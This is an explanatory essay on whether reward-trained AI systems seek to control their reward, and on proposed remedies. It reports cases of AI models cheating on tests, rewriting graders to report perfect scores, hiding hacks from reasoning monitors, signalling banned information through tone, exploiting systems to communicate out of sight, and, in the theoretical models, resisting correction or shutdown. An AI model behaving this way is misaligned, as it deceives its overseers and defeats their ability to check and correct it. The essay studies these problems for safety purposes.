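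*From AGI to ASI*, which Hutter wrote with Legg, Orseau and 11 others, has an even calmer tone. It says that reinforcement learning "potentially" faces failures such as the delusion box. It describes an agent's resistance to being switched off as a technical problem with known solutions in theory, but calls turning them into practical guarantees for the most advanced systems an open challenge. Because the paper has 14 authors, its emphasis may not be what any one of them would have chosen.

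Hutter still works at DeepMind, according to AIML (2025), a machine-learning institute in Adelaide. His job gives him a reason to prefer the view that good design can solve the problem, although he already worked there when he signed the statement about human survival.

Hutter's recent book, *Job-Less Utopia*, is about the economics of a world in which things go well and AI does most of the work. According to a review with the same title, AI wrote nearly every sentence of the book, as Hutter openly says. The reviewer picked it up in search of "non-doomer" views of the future. Hutter would have little reason to plan such an economy if he expected extinction whatever people did. His position seems to be that long-term reward maximizers would probably be fatal, but that people can still choose to build something else.

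## Do systems trained on reward try to control it?

Unlike AIXI, a trained neural network might not choose its actions to get reward. In a 2022 essay, the AI safety researcher Alex Turner argued that "reward is not the optimization target" of such a network. In his view, reward shapes a system's habits during training, and the finished system need not pursue reward.

### Two robots with the same record

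Suppose two bottle-collecting robots have trained in the same office, where a counter in the bin awards one point per bottle. Both now collect every bottle they can find. The first robot is a planner. Before each move, it uses a model of what produces points to work out which action will bring the most. The second has learned only a set of responses. It reaches out when its camera shows a bottle and heads for the bin when it is holding one.

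If somebody leaves the counter's control panel open, so that pressing a key adds 1,000 points, the planner predicts the points and presses the key. The second robot drives past because its training never connected the panel with any of its actions. If somebody unplugs the counter instead, the planner stops collecting bottles once it works out that they no longer earn points, while the second robot carries on as before.

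Turner was writing mainly about policy-gradient methods, which developers often use to train language models. After an action, these methods change the network like this:

θ ← θ + α × G × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) stands for the numbers in the network, α (alpha) sets the size of the change, and G is the return that followed the action. π(a | s) is the probability the policy gives to action a in situation s, and the last term is the direction of change that makes that action more likely. So the more reward follows an action, the more the update strengthens it. Reward appears in the training formula, but the policy only needs to take in the situation and output an action. In AIXI's formula, by contrast, expected reward is part of the rule that picks the action.

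This kind of training strengthens only what the agent has tried. If the second robot bumps the key once in 10,000 steps, it has about a 10% chance of doing so during 1,000 steps of training. If it never does, the 1,000 points have no effect on the network. But a single bump would cause a very large update, and the robot could pick up the habit of pressing the key without knowing what the counter is for.

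IBM Research's *How the wrong training environment can teach AI models to misbehave* describes the same pattern in language models. Researchers trained models in environments with loopholes and tracked both task performance and cheating. In some cases, including one where models could grade themselves, the models found the exploit by chance, were rewarded for it, and used it more and more. Self-grading comes close to reward tampering, but chance discovery and reinforcement are enough to explain it.

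Turner also compared training with evolution. Evolution selected people for leaving descendants, yet few people try to have as many as possible. In training, reward coincides with other things, such as bottles reaching the bin, so selecting for reward equally selects for an interest in those things. A robot that came to care about tidy offices would have a reason to leave the key alone, because pressing it would train the robot to press keys instead of tidying.

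*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes an odd habit that reward shaped in OpenAI's models. The company trained a "Nerdy" personality with a reward model that happened to give higher scores to answers mentioning goblins and similar creatures. It then trained newer models partly on such answers, and several versions of ChatGPT became fixated on goblins. A system that planned for reward would presumably have mentioned goblins only when doing so earned reward.

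### Why training might still produce a planner

Michael Cohen, who wrote the 2022 argument with Hutter and Osborne, told the Hear This Idea podcast that the problem of reinforcement learning is to find a program that successfully selects its actions to maximise reward. On this view, a set of learned habits is a poor solution, and progress means finding better ones. His video-game example supports this reply to Turner. Turner describes what current methods tend to produce, while Cohen describes what researchers are trying to build, so if both are right, the danger grows as the methods improve.

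The writer Gwern has argued that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, according to *When is reward ever the optimization target*, a question posted on LessWrong. The argument is most convincing for algorithms that learn a model to predict reward and then search for actions with high predicted reward, as the first robot does. Turner's essay dealt mainly with algorithms that have no such model. He agreed that AIXI would seize its reward, but didn't think real systems would become more like AIXI as they improved.

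Language models raise a further difficulty for Turner's argument. They are trained on a vast amount of human text before reinforcement learning begins, so they already have some concept of rewards, tests and graders. A model may start a coding task by reasoning about what the grader will check. If this raises its score, training will strengthen that way of reasoning. Turner has conceded that he did not appreciate this in 2022, and now considers reward seeking more likely than he did then.

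Training on more tasks, for longer, may also favour systems that model their reward, even if nobody wants such a system. A model that trains on 1,000 kinds of task practises each particular skill on about one task in 1,000, but on every task it can practise working out how somebody will grade it.

The two kinds of robot behave identically until somebody opens the panel or unplugs the counter, so a test has to separate reward from success at the task. Turner proposes offering a system a choice between reward without a finished task and a finished task without reward. He would consider his prediction wrong if ordinary training produced a system that chose the reward more than 70% of the time, across varied tasks, and interfered with the reward signal. He adds that a model's written reasoning can't settle the matter, because its words about getting a high reward may only mean doing well.

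Reward seekers could also differ in how far ahead they look. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* distinguishes systems that seek reward for one training episode, or only for what follows a single action, from systems that seek influence after release. It puts rote tricks, such as writing in the expected answer to a faulty test, in a different category. A system that seeks only a high score on a two-hour coding task might tamper with the grader but would have no reason to guard the grader next week. An experiment that finds no such guarding therefore doesn't rule out reward seeking.

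### From flattery to editing the reward

In an early experiment on reward tampering in 2024, Anthropic researchers trained language models on a series of tasks that the models could game for more reward, beginning with flattery of a user's political views. Then they gave the models access to the code that calculated their reward, access they had not had in the earlier training. In about 33,000 trials, the models edited that code well under 1% of the time. In a handful of cases they also altered tests that might have exposed the change.

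This was real reward tampering, and the few attempts to hide it are a small step toward keeping control of the reward channel. It shows that training on easy gaming can lead to more serious behavior that nobody trained for. But Turner thinks the result supports his view, because the models had an obvious way to raise their reward and almost always ignored it. Both readings fit the numbers. The models of 2024 were also much less able than current ones to notice such an opportunity and plan around it, so the low rate is weak evidence about systems in 2026.

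### What o3 did on METR's tests

By 2025, cheating was common enough to interfere with measurements of what models could do. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025) reports tests by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. It focuses on OpenAI's o3, which METR ran on two sets of programming and AI research tasks. The model cheated in 0.7% of runs on the first set and about 30% on the second, where it eventually cheated in every run of one task. METR suggests that o3 cheated more on the second set because it could see the whole scoring program, though those tasks may also have been harder.

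The true rates are probably higher. When METR compared two ways of finding cheating by an earlier model, both found the same two cases, but each missed at least one that the other found.

Most of this was reward hacking, such as looking up an answer that the test had already calculated. Some of it went further, as when o3 replaced the scoring program with one that always reported a perfect score. That would have counted as reward tampering if the score had been a reward, but METR's tests don't train the model, so its score earned no reward. METR concludes that o3 learned to cheat in training and carried the behaviour over to similar tests. That fits Turner's account of habits, though a planner that mistook the test for training would have done the same.

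After o3 had planned one such trick, METR asked it whether the plan followed the user's intention. It answered "no" 10 times out of 10, which suggests that ignorance does not explain the cheating in that case. On some other tasks, though, it consistently said its actions were acceptable.

METR also added instructions to one task and counted how often o3's first response contained a plan to cheat. These counts are the percentages Rogero reproduces, converted to numbers of runs.

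| Instruction added | Runs with a plan to cheat, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| None | 16 |
| Use only methods the designer probably intended | 19 |
| Do not cheat | 16 |
| Do not reward hack | 14 |
| The work will help Alzheimer's researchers, so take no shortcuts | 14 |

With 20 runs per instruction, even the gap between 19 and 14 could be due to chance, so the table does not show that asking for honest methods makes things worse. It does show that a plain request was not enough. People who took METR's tests had a financial incentive to score well, yet METR knows of only one who cheated in a comparable way. (People had easier ways to cheat, such as starting the clock late, and occasionally used them.)

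o3 was also remarkably open. It described its tricks in its answers and in its reasoning, and the resulting programs usually failed in ways that anyone could see. An agent trying to keep control of its reward for a long time would have been foolish to behave like this. One that cared only about its score on the present task had much less reason to hide anything.

### When cheating spreads to other behaviour

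In November 2025 Anthropic published a study of reward hacking in its production training. Models that learned to reward hack became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, according to Rogero. Training on human feedback removed this behaviour from casual chats but not from more complex tasks.

The finding is worrying whether or not the models wanted reward. A reward maximizer might disrupt a monitor to protect its reward channel. But sabotaging safety research brings no obvious reward, so the theory of universal agents explains only part of the result. Another possible explanation is that a model rewarded for cheating starts to act like a character who cheats, and in human writing such characters tend to do other bad things too.

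The study's most successful remedy, telling the models during training that reward hacking was allowed, supports this second explanation. The models could still earn reward by cheating, but their wider misbehaviour fell. If the original training had simply produced reward seekers, permission to cheat should have made little difference to how eagerly they sought reward. Rogero cautions that the method has gaps and that researchers don't understand well why it works. The study is therefore good evidence that reward hacking can lead to attacks on oversight, but weaker evidence that models attack oversight to keep their reward.

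### Cheating in 2026

Newer models cheat in more elaborate ways. Rogero works for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence, but most of the overview's figures come from other organisations. The table includes tests by METR, Anthropic and the coding company Cursor, and a study of real coding sessions by the research group Transluce.

| Source and date | What it examined | Result | Kind of behaviour |
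|---|---|---|---|
| METR, February to March | Claude Opus 4.6 on an early version of MirrorCode, a set of programming tasks | Tried to cheat in about 80% of attempts | Reward hacking |
| Anthropic, March | Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a test of web research | 2 successful and 16 failed attempts to recover the answer key | Reward hacking |
| Cursor, June | 731 runs by Claude Opus 4.8 Max on SWE-bench Pro, a programming test | 63% of successful solutions came from retrieving a known one | Reward hacking |
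| Transluce, August | Sessions with real users of coding agents | Severe cases of overstating success or weakening review in nearly 2% | Reward hacking, with some interference in oversight |

Cursor's figure depends on another model's judgement of the runs. Programmers also routinely look up known solutions outside an exam. Stealing an answer key is harder to excuse, but it is not reward tampering because it does not change the grader.

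If cheating came from a drive for reward that grew with ability, we might expect more capable models to cheat more. The evidence is mixed. Cursor found that they generally do, except for OpenAI's GPT models. Another test found the same trend, except for Claude, and a third found that more capable models cheated less. Companies train their models differently, which may hide an effect of ability. A more capable model may also honestly solve a task that a weaker one would have cheated on.

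Google DeepMind found large differences even between copies of one model. It set 100 agents running Gemini 3.1 Pro to work on 71 mathematics problems, some of them unsolved, and told all of them not to cheat (summarised in Clark 2026, *Import AI 472*). The agents had solved 37 problems honestly in just under an hour when one of them found a flaw in the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library of successful answers, and within 27 minutes the group had used it to pass the other 34.

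Of the 100 agents, 38 found out about the exploit. Of these, 24 refused to cheat and protested, nine used the exploit readily, and five gave in after hesitating. Some of the 14 that cheated had concluded that the warning about cheating was a bluff, while others had seen cheats beat them to problems they were working on honestly.

That is hard to reconcile with the idea that training had given this model a single overriding desire for a high score. But the protests don't prove that the agents were honest. An agent that has fallen behind in a competition benefits if the organisers disqualify cheats, and at least one protester guessed that the exercise might be a safety test. A minority of the agents hacked the reward, and the experiment shows no attempt to stop people from repairing the grader.

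### Following the grader

OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deception in AI systems, tested reward seeking more directly in a paper published in July 2026. They fine-tuned o3 on claims about what users and developers wanted and about what the grading algorithm would reward. When the two conflicted, o3 strongly favoured what the grader would reward. Rogero reports that this tendency grew as o3's training progressed.

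This is the best experimental evidence so far against Turner's view. A model with only narrow habits would not be expected to change its behaviour after learning something new about the grader. o3 did change, as a system that models its reward would, and more reinforcement learning made the effect stronger. But a model can do what a grader rewards without trying to control the grader. To meet Turner's standard, o3 would also have to interfere with the reward signal.

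OpenAI's agents came closer to what the theory predicts during training that same summer. For more than two months, they exploited an internal software management system, at first passing messages to each other and later gaining administrator control. OpenAI found out only when the system crashed in early July. The company took away the agents' access, repaired the flaws and continued training. Within days the agents had found another way to communicate through the same system, and the attack on Hugging Face followed soon after.

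Here agents regained a useful means of communication after people had taken it away, which is part of what the 2022 argument predicts. They apparently used such means of communication to cheat on their assigned tests. This was reward hacking on a large scale, with a real loss of oversight, but not yet an attempt to hold on to the reward channel. Rogero also points out that the agents were still in training, so their success could have reinforced the behaviour.

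### Gemini 4 Argon

Google's results from October 2026 are milder. Dragan and Popa reported that Gemini 4 Argon did not sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to do so, but that in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading, which is reward hacking. The lack of sabotage is mildly reassuring about attempts to control the reward channel, although a model may hold back only because it recognises the test.

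The training run in which Google accidentally penalised written reasoning is more informative about how reward shapes behaviour. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes further details from Google's safety report. The run was small and was not used for any released model. Signs of reward hacking in the solutions became 26% more common, while words about hacking in the reasoning became 61% less common. If those signs track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, the number not mentioned in the reasoning rose from about 11 to about 46.

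In a comparable run where the grader could no longer see the reasoning, words about hacking stayed roughly as common as before, so the penalty was probably why the model stopped mentioning hacking when the grader could see its reasoning. The policy-gradient formula explains this without any plan to deceive. Sentences that lowered the score became less likely, while the hacks continued to earn reward. For somebody who monitors the model by reading its reasoning, this is as bad as deliberate concealment.

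### Bengio's explanation and a simpler one

Yoshua Bengio thinks the year's incidents have a common cause. In *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?*, a post from September 2026, he explains that reward only adjusts the network during training, but afterwards the system "keeps behaving as if rewards were still coming". He says an AI system "seeks" things in the sense that a plant seeks sunlight. His explanation therefore does not require the network to want reward, and it accounts well for o3's cheating on tests that gave no reward.

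Bengio then treats the trained system as an approximate search for actions that achieve its goals. Larger models and longer training improve the search, so he suggests predicting how future agents will behave by asking what a rational goal-seeker would do. Such an agent would stay in operation, gain control over its surroundings and cooperate with other agents whose goals overlap with its own, because these things help with almost any goal. Training on human text adds to the effect, since people wrote much of it while pursuing their own goals. Bengio expects the misbehaviour to worsen as AI improves, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

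One problem with Bengio's explanation is that developers reward several things at once. Training on coding tasks rewards passing the tests, while training on human approval rewards honesty, or at least the appearance of it. The DeepMind agents that cheated and the ones that protested were both doing something that training may have rewarded. Bengio's explanation fits either result, so it can't predict much without an account of which reward has more influence in which situation.

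A skeptic can explain most of the evidence by supposing only that models learn tricks that worked in training and repeat them in situations that look similar. METR itself thinks its tests probably resemble the environments in which companies train models to get high scores. Reward hacking can also occur without reinforcement learning, in systems that aren't trying to control their score. Rogero describes an image classifier that learned to detect pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital had taken the X-ray, because some hospitals had more cases. It did much worse on unfamiliar scans.

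But learned habits alone do not easily explain how models adapt when a trick stops working. When Alibaba's Qwen team blocked some of the commands that its coding agents used to find answers online, the agents tried other commands. OpenAI's agents found a new route through a system that the company had just repaired, and o3 adjusted to what researchers had told it about the grader. Reinforcement learning seems to have given these models a flexible tendency, more general than a set of habits, to do whatever will pass the current check.

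The experiments show a great deal of reward hacking, some tampering and very little effort to protect a reward once a model has it. That is still far from an agent that would fight to keep a high number in front of a camera forever. This may be partly because the tasks are short, whereas Silver and Sutton want agents that pursue a goal for years. If the tendency to hack and tamper with rewards carries over to such agents, they will have much more to gain from protecting the reward channel.

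## How could the reward problem be solved?

The obvious defence against reward tampering is to put the equipment that determines the reward out of the agent's reach. Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolation or encryption to work indefinitely, because a capable enough agent may find a way around most defences. Barto's limits on unwanted behaviour and Silver's user-adjusted reward don't remove the agent's incentive to tamper. Several groups have therefore tried to design agents that would gain nothing by tampering, or that would let people correct them.

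### A machine that is unsure what people want

Stuart Russell wants developers to stop giving machines fixed objectives. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) lists his three principles. The machine's only aim is to satisfy human preferences, it starts out uncertain what those preferences are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016), which Russell co-wrote, analyzes how such a machine would treat its own off switch. The machine can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person who knows what the action is worth to her either allows it or switches the machine off.

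Suppose the bottle robot is about to clear what looks like rubbish from its owner's desk. There is a 60% chance that she would welcome this, which would be worth +10 to her, and a 40% chance that the robot would clear away papers she needs, which would be worth −20.

| Robot's choice | Expected value to the owner |
|---|---|
| Clear the desk at once | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−20) = −2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 |
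| Propose it and wait | 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6 |

Waiting is best because the owner presses the switch only when clearing the desk would do harm. The robot is trying to get what she wants, so it loses nothing when she stops it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that waiting is never worse than the alternatives if the owner always chooses correctly, and that it is strictly better if the robot is also unsure whether the action would help or harm her.

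The advantage comes from the information in her choice. If a coin decided whether to press the switch, waiting would be worth half of −2, or −1, and the robot would do better to switch itself off. An ordinary reward maximizer treats its reward function as certain, so when someone presses the switch, it learns nothing about what it should be doing and only loses reward.

### When the machine stops deferring

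Suppose that after a year of watching the owner, the robot is 99% sure that she wants the desk cleared. Acting at once is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7, and waiting is worth 9.9, so the advantage of waiting has shrunk from 6 to 0.2. If the owner makes the wrong choice with probability e, then:

value of waiting = 9.9 × (1 − e) − 0.2 × e

If e is above about 2%, this falls below 9.7 and the robot does better to ignore her. With the original odds, waiting would have been the best choice unless she was wrong more than 43% of the time.

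Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give a general formula for a robot whose belief about the action's value follows a bell curve:

advantage of waiting = σ² × k − |μ| × Pr(C)

Here μ is the value the robot expects, σ² measures its uncertainty, and Pr(C) is the chance that the person overrules its best guess. The number k measures how much more likely the person is to allow an action as its value rises. The robot has more reason to wait when it is more uncertain and when the person's choices closely follow her interests.

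The main objection to Russell's proposal is that a machine's deference could fade as it becomes more capable, because people make mistakes and a machine that keeps learning becomes more certain about what they want. A designer would want this to some extent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and think it would be irresponsible for the car to let the child switch it off.

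They reply that designers should make the machine's uncertainty accurate, since an overconfident machine will be hard to correct. They add that even a machine that knew a person's preferences perfectly could lack some fact about the world. For example, a robot may know that its owner likes a clear desk but not that an auditor is coming for the papers on it.

This reply works for a machine with sound judgement. But people most need an off switch when the machine has gone wrong, and its estimate of its own certainty may be part of the fault. A robot that is 99% sure for bad reasons does the same calculation and ignores its owner. Everitt and colleagues identify one way this could happen. The machine never observes people's preferences directly, so its designer has to specify how behaviour reveals them. If the designer gets this wrong, the machine may dismiss a correction as uninformative.

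Designers could make the machine more uncertain than the evidence justifies, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this made it less useful, especially when it had many actions to choose from. Their game covers only one decision, and the off switch is the machine's only source of information. They acknowledge that a machine with another source might disable the switch, get the information it needed, and then decide for itself.

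*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any belief the robot might hold and any pattern of human error. The robot's choice then depends on just five statistics, but someone still has to estimate them for real people.

Michael Cohen, who was about to join Russell's group at Berkeley, raised a different problem on the podcast Hear This Idea. Recorded human behaviour, he said, is ambiguous in the same way as reward. A machine that watches recordings of people tidying an office might conclude that they wanted a tidy office, or that they wanted recordings of human-like actions to reach the machine. If it accepted the second explanation, it would take over the recording equipment. Cohen thought a machine might be more likely to reject this explanation from the start than the corresponding explanation about reward. That seems right, since people seldom tidy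 an office in order to be recorded.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

Everitt and colleagues distinguish two kinds of reward tampering. An agent can change the reward function, as the bottle robot would if it reprogrammed its counter to award 1,000 points per bottle. Or it can give the function false information, for example by showing the counter's sensor a photograph of bottles. Their own example of this second kind is a self-driving car that finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination, and stops driving.

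Their main remedy for changes to the reward function develops a 2007 proposal by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber. The agent judges every future by the reward function it has now:

ordinary agent: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; θₜ)

present-reward agent, choosing at time k: maximise Σ R(Sₜ; θₖ)

Sₜ is the state of the world at a future time t, θₜ is the reward function at that time, and θₖ is the reward function when the agent makes its choice. As an ordinary agent, the robot would expect 10,000 points from reprogramming the counter and then collecting 10 bottles. As a present-reward agent, it would expect 10, the same as without the reprogramming, so it would have no reason to touch the counter.

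People also change reward functions for good reasons, such as correcting a mistake. To see how different agents would respond, Everitt and colleagues describe a small grid containing rocks and diamonds. The designers want diamonds, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. A user on the grid corrects the mistake if the agent passes by. The agent can also step on tiles that switch the reward for each kind of object between −1 and +1.

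| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary reward maximizer | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Present-reward agent that foresees how a correction would change its later actions | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Present-reward agent that plans as if its reward function will never change | Neither avoids the user nor uses the tiles, and collects diamonds |
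| Agent that treats the user's correction as evidence about the intended reward | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |

The last agent follows Russell's approach. A present-reward agent with foresight resists correction because the correction would make its future self pursue something it doesn't value now. The health assistant did this when it reassured its exhausted user in order to keep its old reward weights. An assistant that planned as if its weights would never change would not have that reason to reassure the user. It would also have no reason to protect its reward function from accidents, so designers have to decide whether accepting correction or preventing such accidents matters more.

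To deal with false information, Everitt and colleagues favour computing the reward from the agent's own beliefs about the world. The robot knows it is holding up a photograph, so its beliefs still describe an empty bin and it gets no reward. But the reward function has to interpret those beliefs correctly, and nobody can yet do that reliably for a large neural network.

The analysis also assumes that the reward function affects the world only through the agent's actions. This assumption could fail if, for instance, other agents could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to show them that it will cooperate. A present-reward agent will still knock over the bin if its present reward function rewards that. Everitt and colleagues say that choosing a good reward function remains a separate problem.

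The results of Everitt and colleagues hold however capable the agent becomes, which is not true of most safety methods. But they apply only to an agent that plans with the formula its designer chose. As Turner argued, a network trained in the ordinary way may not plan with any such formula. Everitt and colleagues described turning their principles into practical algorithms as an important next step.

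### Approval before results

In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) tested a remedy that changes the training itself, called "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". Ordinary reinforcement learning credits an action with the rewards that come after it, whereas MONA credits it only with its immediate reward plus an approval score from an overseer, who may be a person or another AI model. The overseer sets that score by predicting how useful the action will be, without waiting to see what happens. In the return formula, MONA sets the discount rate γ to zero and leaves the overseer to consider later consequences.

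MONA targets multi-step tricks, in which an early action sets up a later reward. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. The tests earned reward for being correct but not for being thorough. Suppose that easy tests and thorough tests both earn 1 point, and that the model's code then earns 1 point on the easy tests but 0.6 on the thorough ones. Ordinary training credits the easy tests with 2 points and the thorough ones with 1.6, so the model learns to write easy tests. Under MONA, both kinds earn 1 point, so the model gains nothing by making its later work easier.

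| Task | Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|---|
| Write tests, then write code to pass them | Easy tests, a high measured score and poor code | A lower measured score but better code |
| Rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it | Hid the nationality in the rewritten text | Did not use nationality, and scored about as well as possible without it |
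| Push one box into a hole while a camera watches, in a simple grid | Blocked the camera and pushed in two boxes | Pushed in one box |

The loan experiment is the most worrying for anyone who relies on monitoring. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the rewarded decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality and found almost none. But the ordinarily trained model had learned to describe the same finances warmly for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one, and it used this difference in tone to make its decision. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinarily trained model's score fell sharply, while the MONA model's score hardly changed.

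MONA stops working if the overseer's approval depends on results. In a variant of the loan experiment, the researchers based the overseer's approval on the decision that a separate, fixed model made after reading the summary. The trained model soon began to signal nationality through tone again, because this led the fixed model to make decisions that earned more reward.

This puts MONA at odds with Silver and Sutton, who want rewards to depend on what happened. Under MONA, the rater has to judge an action before seeing its results, like judging a cake from the recipe. That protects against plans the rater doesn't understand, but it also rules out some very good ones. In 2016, AlphaGo's Move 37 against the champion Lee Sedol looked like a blunder to experts but turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think a MONA agent would find such a move difficult, if not impossible, to learn,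 because it would surprise the rater too.

MONA doesn't prevent single-step tricks, such as a flattering answer or code that just prints the expected output. The agent still gains by making an action look better to the overseer than it is. Each step has to be too small for the agent to do unacceptable harm in it, and nobody knows how small that is for a superintelligence. The experiments were also modest, with only two steps in each language-model task.

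Farquhar and colleagues did not recommend MONA for the systems of January 2025. They thought those systems were too weak, and too rarely used in dangerous settings, to justify the loss of performance. They made an exception for developers who can't tolerate even rare hidden failures and don't trust their monitors to catch them all. After the incidents of 2026, more developers may be in that position.

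### Short horizons, imitation and caution

Cohen and colleagues assessed several other remedies in their 2022 paper. Cohen explained the main ones and his worries about them on the podcast Hear This Idea.

An agent with a **short horizon** cares only about its next few rewards. Taking over the world in an hour is hard, but an agent that cares only about the next hour might find a way to break the clock that determines when the hour ends. That could take much less time than a takeover, so people should ask how long it would take.

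Cohen would add physical isolation. The person who gives the rewards sits in a sealed room with the agent, which can only display text, and the agent receives its last reward before the door opens. The agent might still deceive the person to get a higher reward, but it gains nothing from what happens after she leaves. This is meant to make lasting control impossible, which would make one of the assumptions behind the 2022 argument false. The agent can still learn from all its earlier sessions, but everyone else benefits only from what the person understands and brings out with her.

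**Imitation** trains a system to do what a human would do in the same situation. Cohen said that ideally everyone would stick with this approach. No human has ever taken over the world, so an imitator that did so would be making an obvious error. Some safety researchers disagree that advanced imitators would be safe, but Cohen hasn't found their arguments convincing. The larger difficulty is that companies want something better than imitation, so they add reinforcement learning to language models.

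**Quantilization** is a compromise between imitation and maximisation. The system imitates a person on one of her better days, for example by choosing at random among the best 10% of the things she might do. If q is the fraction it chooses from, then:

chance of an action ≤ (chance that the person would take it) / q

With q at 0.1, the system takes an action at most once in 100,000 times if a person would take it once in a million. Cohen thought q could safely be as small as one in a trillion if the imitation were exact. But real imitators are uncertain, and might give a strange action a one-in-a-million chance just because their data doesn't rule it out. With q at one in a trillion, the formula then sets no limit on that action, and the system again picks whatever scores highest. Cohen has worked on an imitator that asks for another demonstration when it is unsure, which might solve this.

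**Risk aversion**, in Cohen's sense, means that the agent keeps several explanations of the world that fit its experience and judges each action by the worst plausible one. For example, the agent could hold a piece of paper in front of its camera. This brings a reward of 1 per step under one explanation, but 0 under another because people switch the agent off. Honest work brings 0.6 under both, so its worst case is better and the agent keeps working. If every option looks bad, the agent asks a human mentor to act and learns from the result.

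An agent like this will avoid unfamiliar disasters only if at least one of its explanations predicts them. If it is too pessimistic, it will never do much better than its mentor. Cohen expected the agent to outperform humans eventually, and a practical system called RAMBO encouraged him. In RAMBO, one neural network looks for a good policy while another makes the predicted results as bad as the data allow.

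Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* uses the term differently, for AI systems that value each extra unit of resources less than the one before. Such a system would take a guaranteed $40 over a 50% chance of $100. People could then pay a misaligned system not to rebel. In the earlier example, the agent would try to seize its reward channel once its chance of success passed 60%. If it valued its total reward at the square root of the amount, it would wait until the chance passed 77%. This margin is useful, but only while people can credibly threaten to stop the agent.

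### Agents that no test could clear

Cohen and Russell, with Bengio and the legal scholars Noam Kolt and Gillian Hadfield, have also argued that people should not build some agents at all. Their paper in *Science*, *Regulating advanced artificial agents* (Cohen, Kolt and colleagues, 2024), extends the worry about reward to long-term planning agents in general. Any agent that plans far ahead for a goal may have a reason to deceive people and escape their control, whether or not the goal is a reward.

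They also think testing is unlikely to reveal the danger. An agent that rebels only when its chance of success is above 60% will behave well in 10,000 tests where its chance is 1%. Giving it a real chance above 60% would reveal the danger, but nobody should do that. Testers could fake the opportunity, but a sufficiently capable agent may recognise the fake.

The central rule of one proposal is that governments should not permit developers to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. To enforce this rule, governments would strictly control the resources needed to build such agents. The proposal also includes mandatory reporting, so that regulators could learn of such a project before it was complete.

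"Sufficiently capable" is hard to define. If regulators set the line by computing power, better algorithms will let developers build the same agent below it, and Sutton's new laboratory is trying to find such algorithms. *Position* (2025) proposes regulating agents by the sequences of actions they carry out autonomously. Regulators could observe these sequences more directly, but they are an imperfect sign of long-term planning. The bottle robot may work alone for 10,000 steps without planning past the next bottle, whereas an agent that needs human approval for each email it drafts could be following a plan that takes years.

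Another objection is that the rule would forbid a valuable technology because of a theory. Silver and Sutton hope long-term planning will produce new medicines and materials, and trained systems have so far made very little effort to protect a reward once they have it. Cohen and colleagues can answer that present systems are too weak to gain much from a takeover, so their behaviour is little evidence of how stronger ones would behave. This is a fair answer, but it would make the theory nearly impossible to refute if behaviour were the only evidence. Better methods for reading a network's goals from its internal workings would give both sides another kind of evidence.

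A ban would also have to hold in every country able to build such agents. Sutton doubts that governments can coordinate that widely, and would oppose such coordination as central control even if they could.

Two major AI laws do not adopt the central rule of forbidding agents that are capable and plan far ahead. The European Union's AI Act began to apply its requirements for general-purpose models in August 2025, and California enacted its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act that September. Both laws use computing power to identify the models that need most attention, and require the developers of those models to assess severe risks and report serious incidents. This overlaps with the reporting that Cohen and colleagues want. But both laws rely heavily on developers' own assessments, and Cohen and colleagues think no test could justify going ahead with the agents they want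 to forbid.
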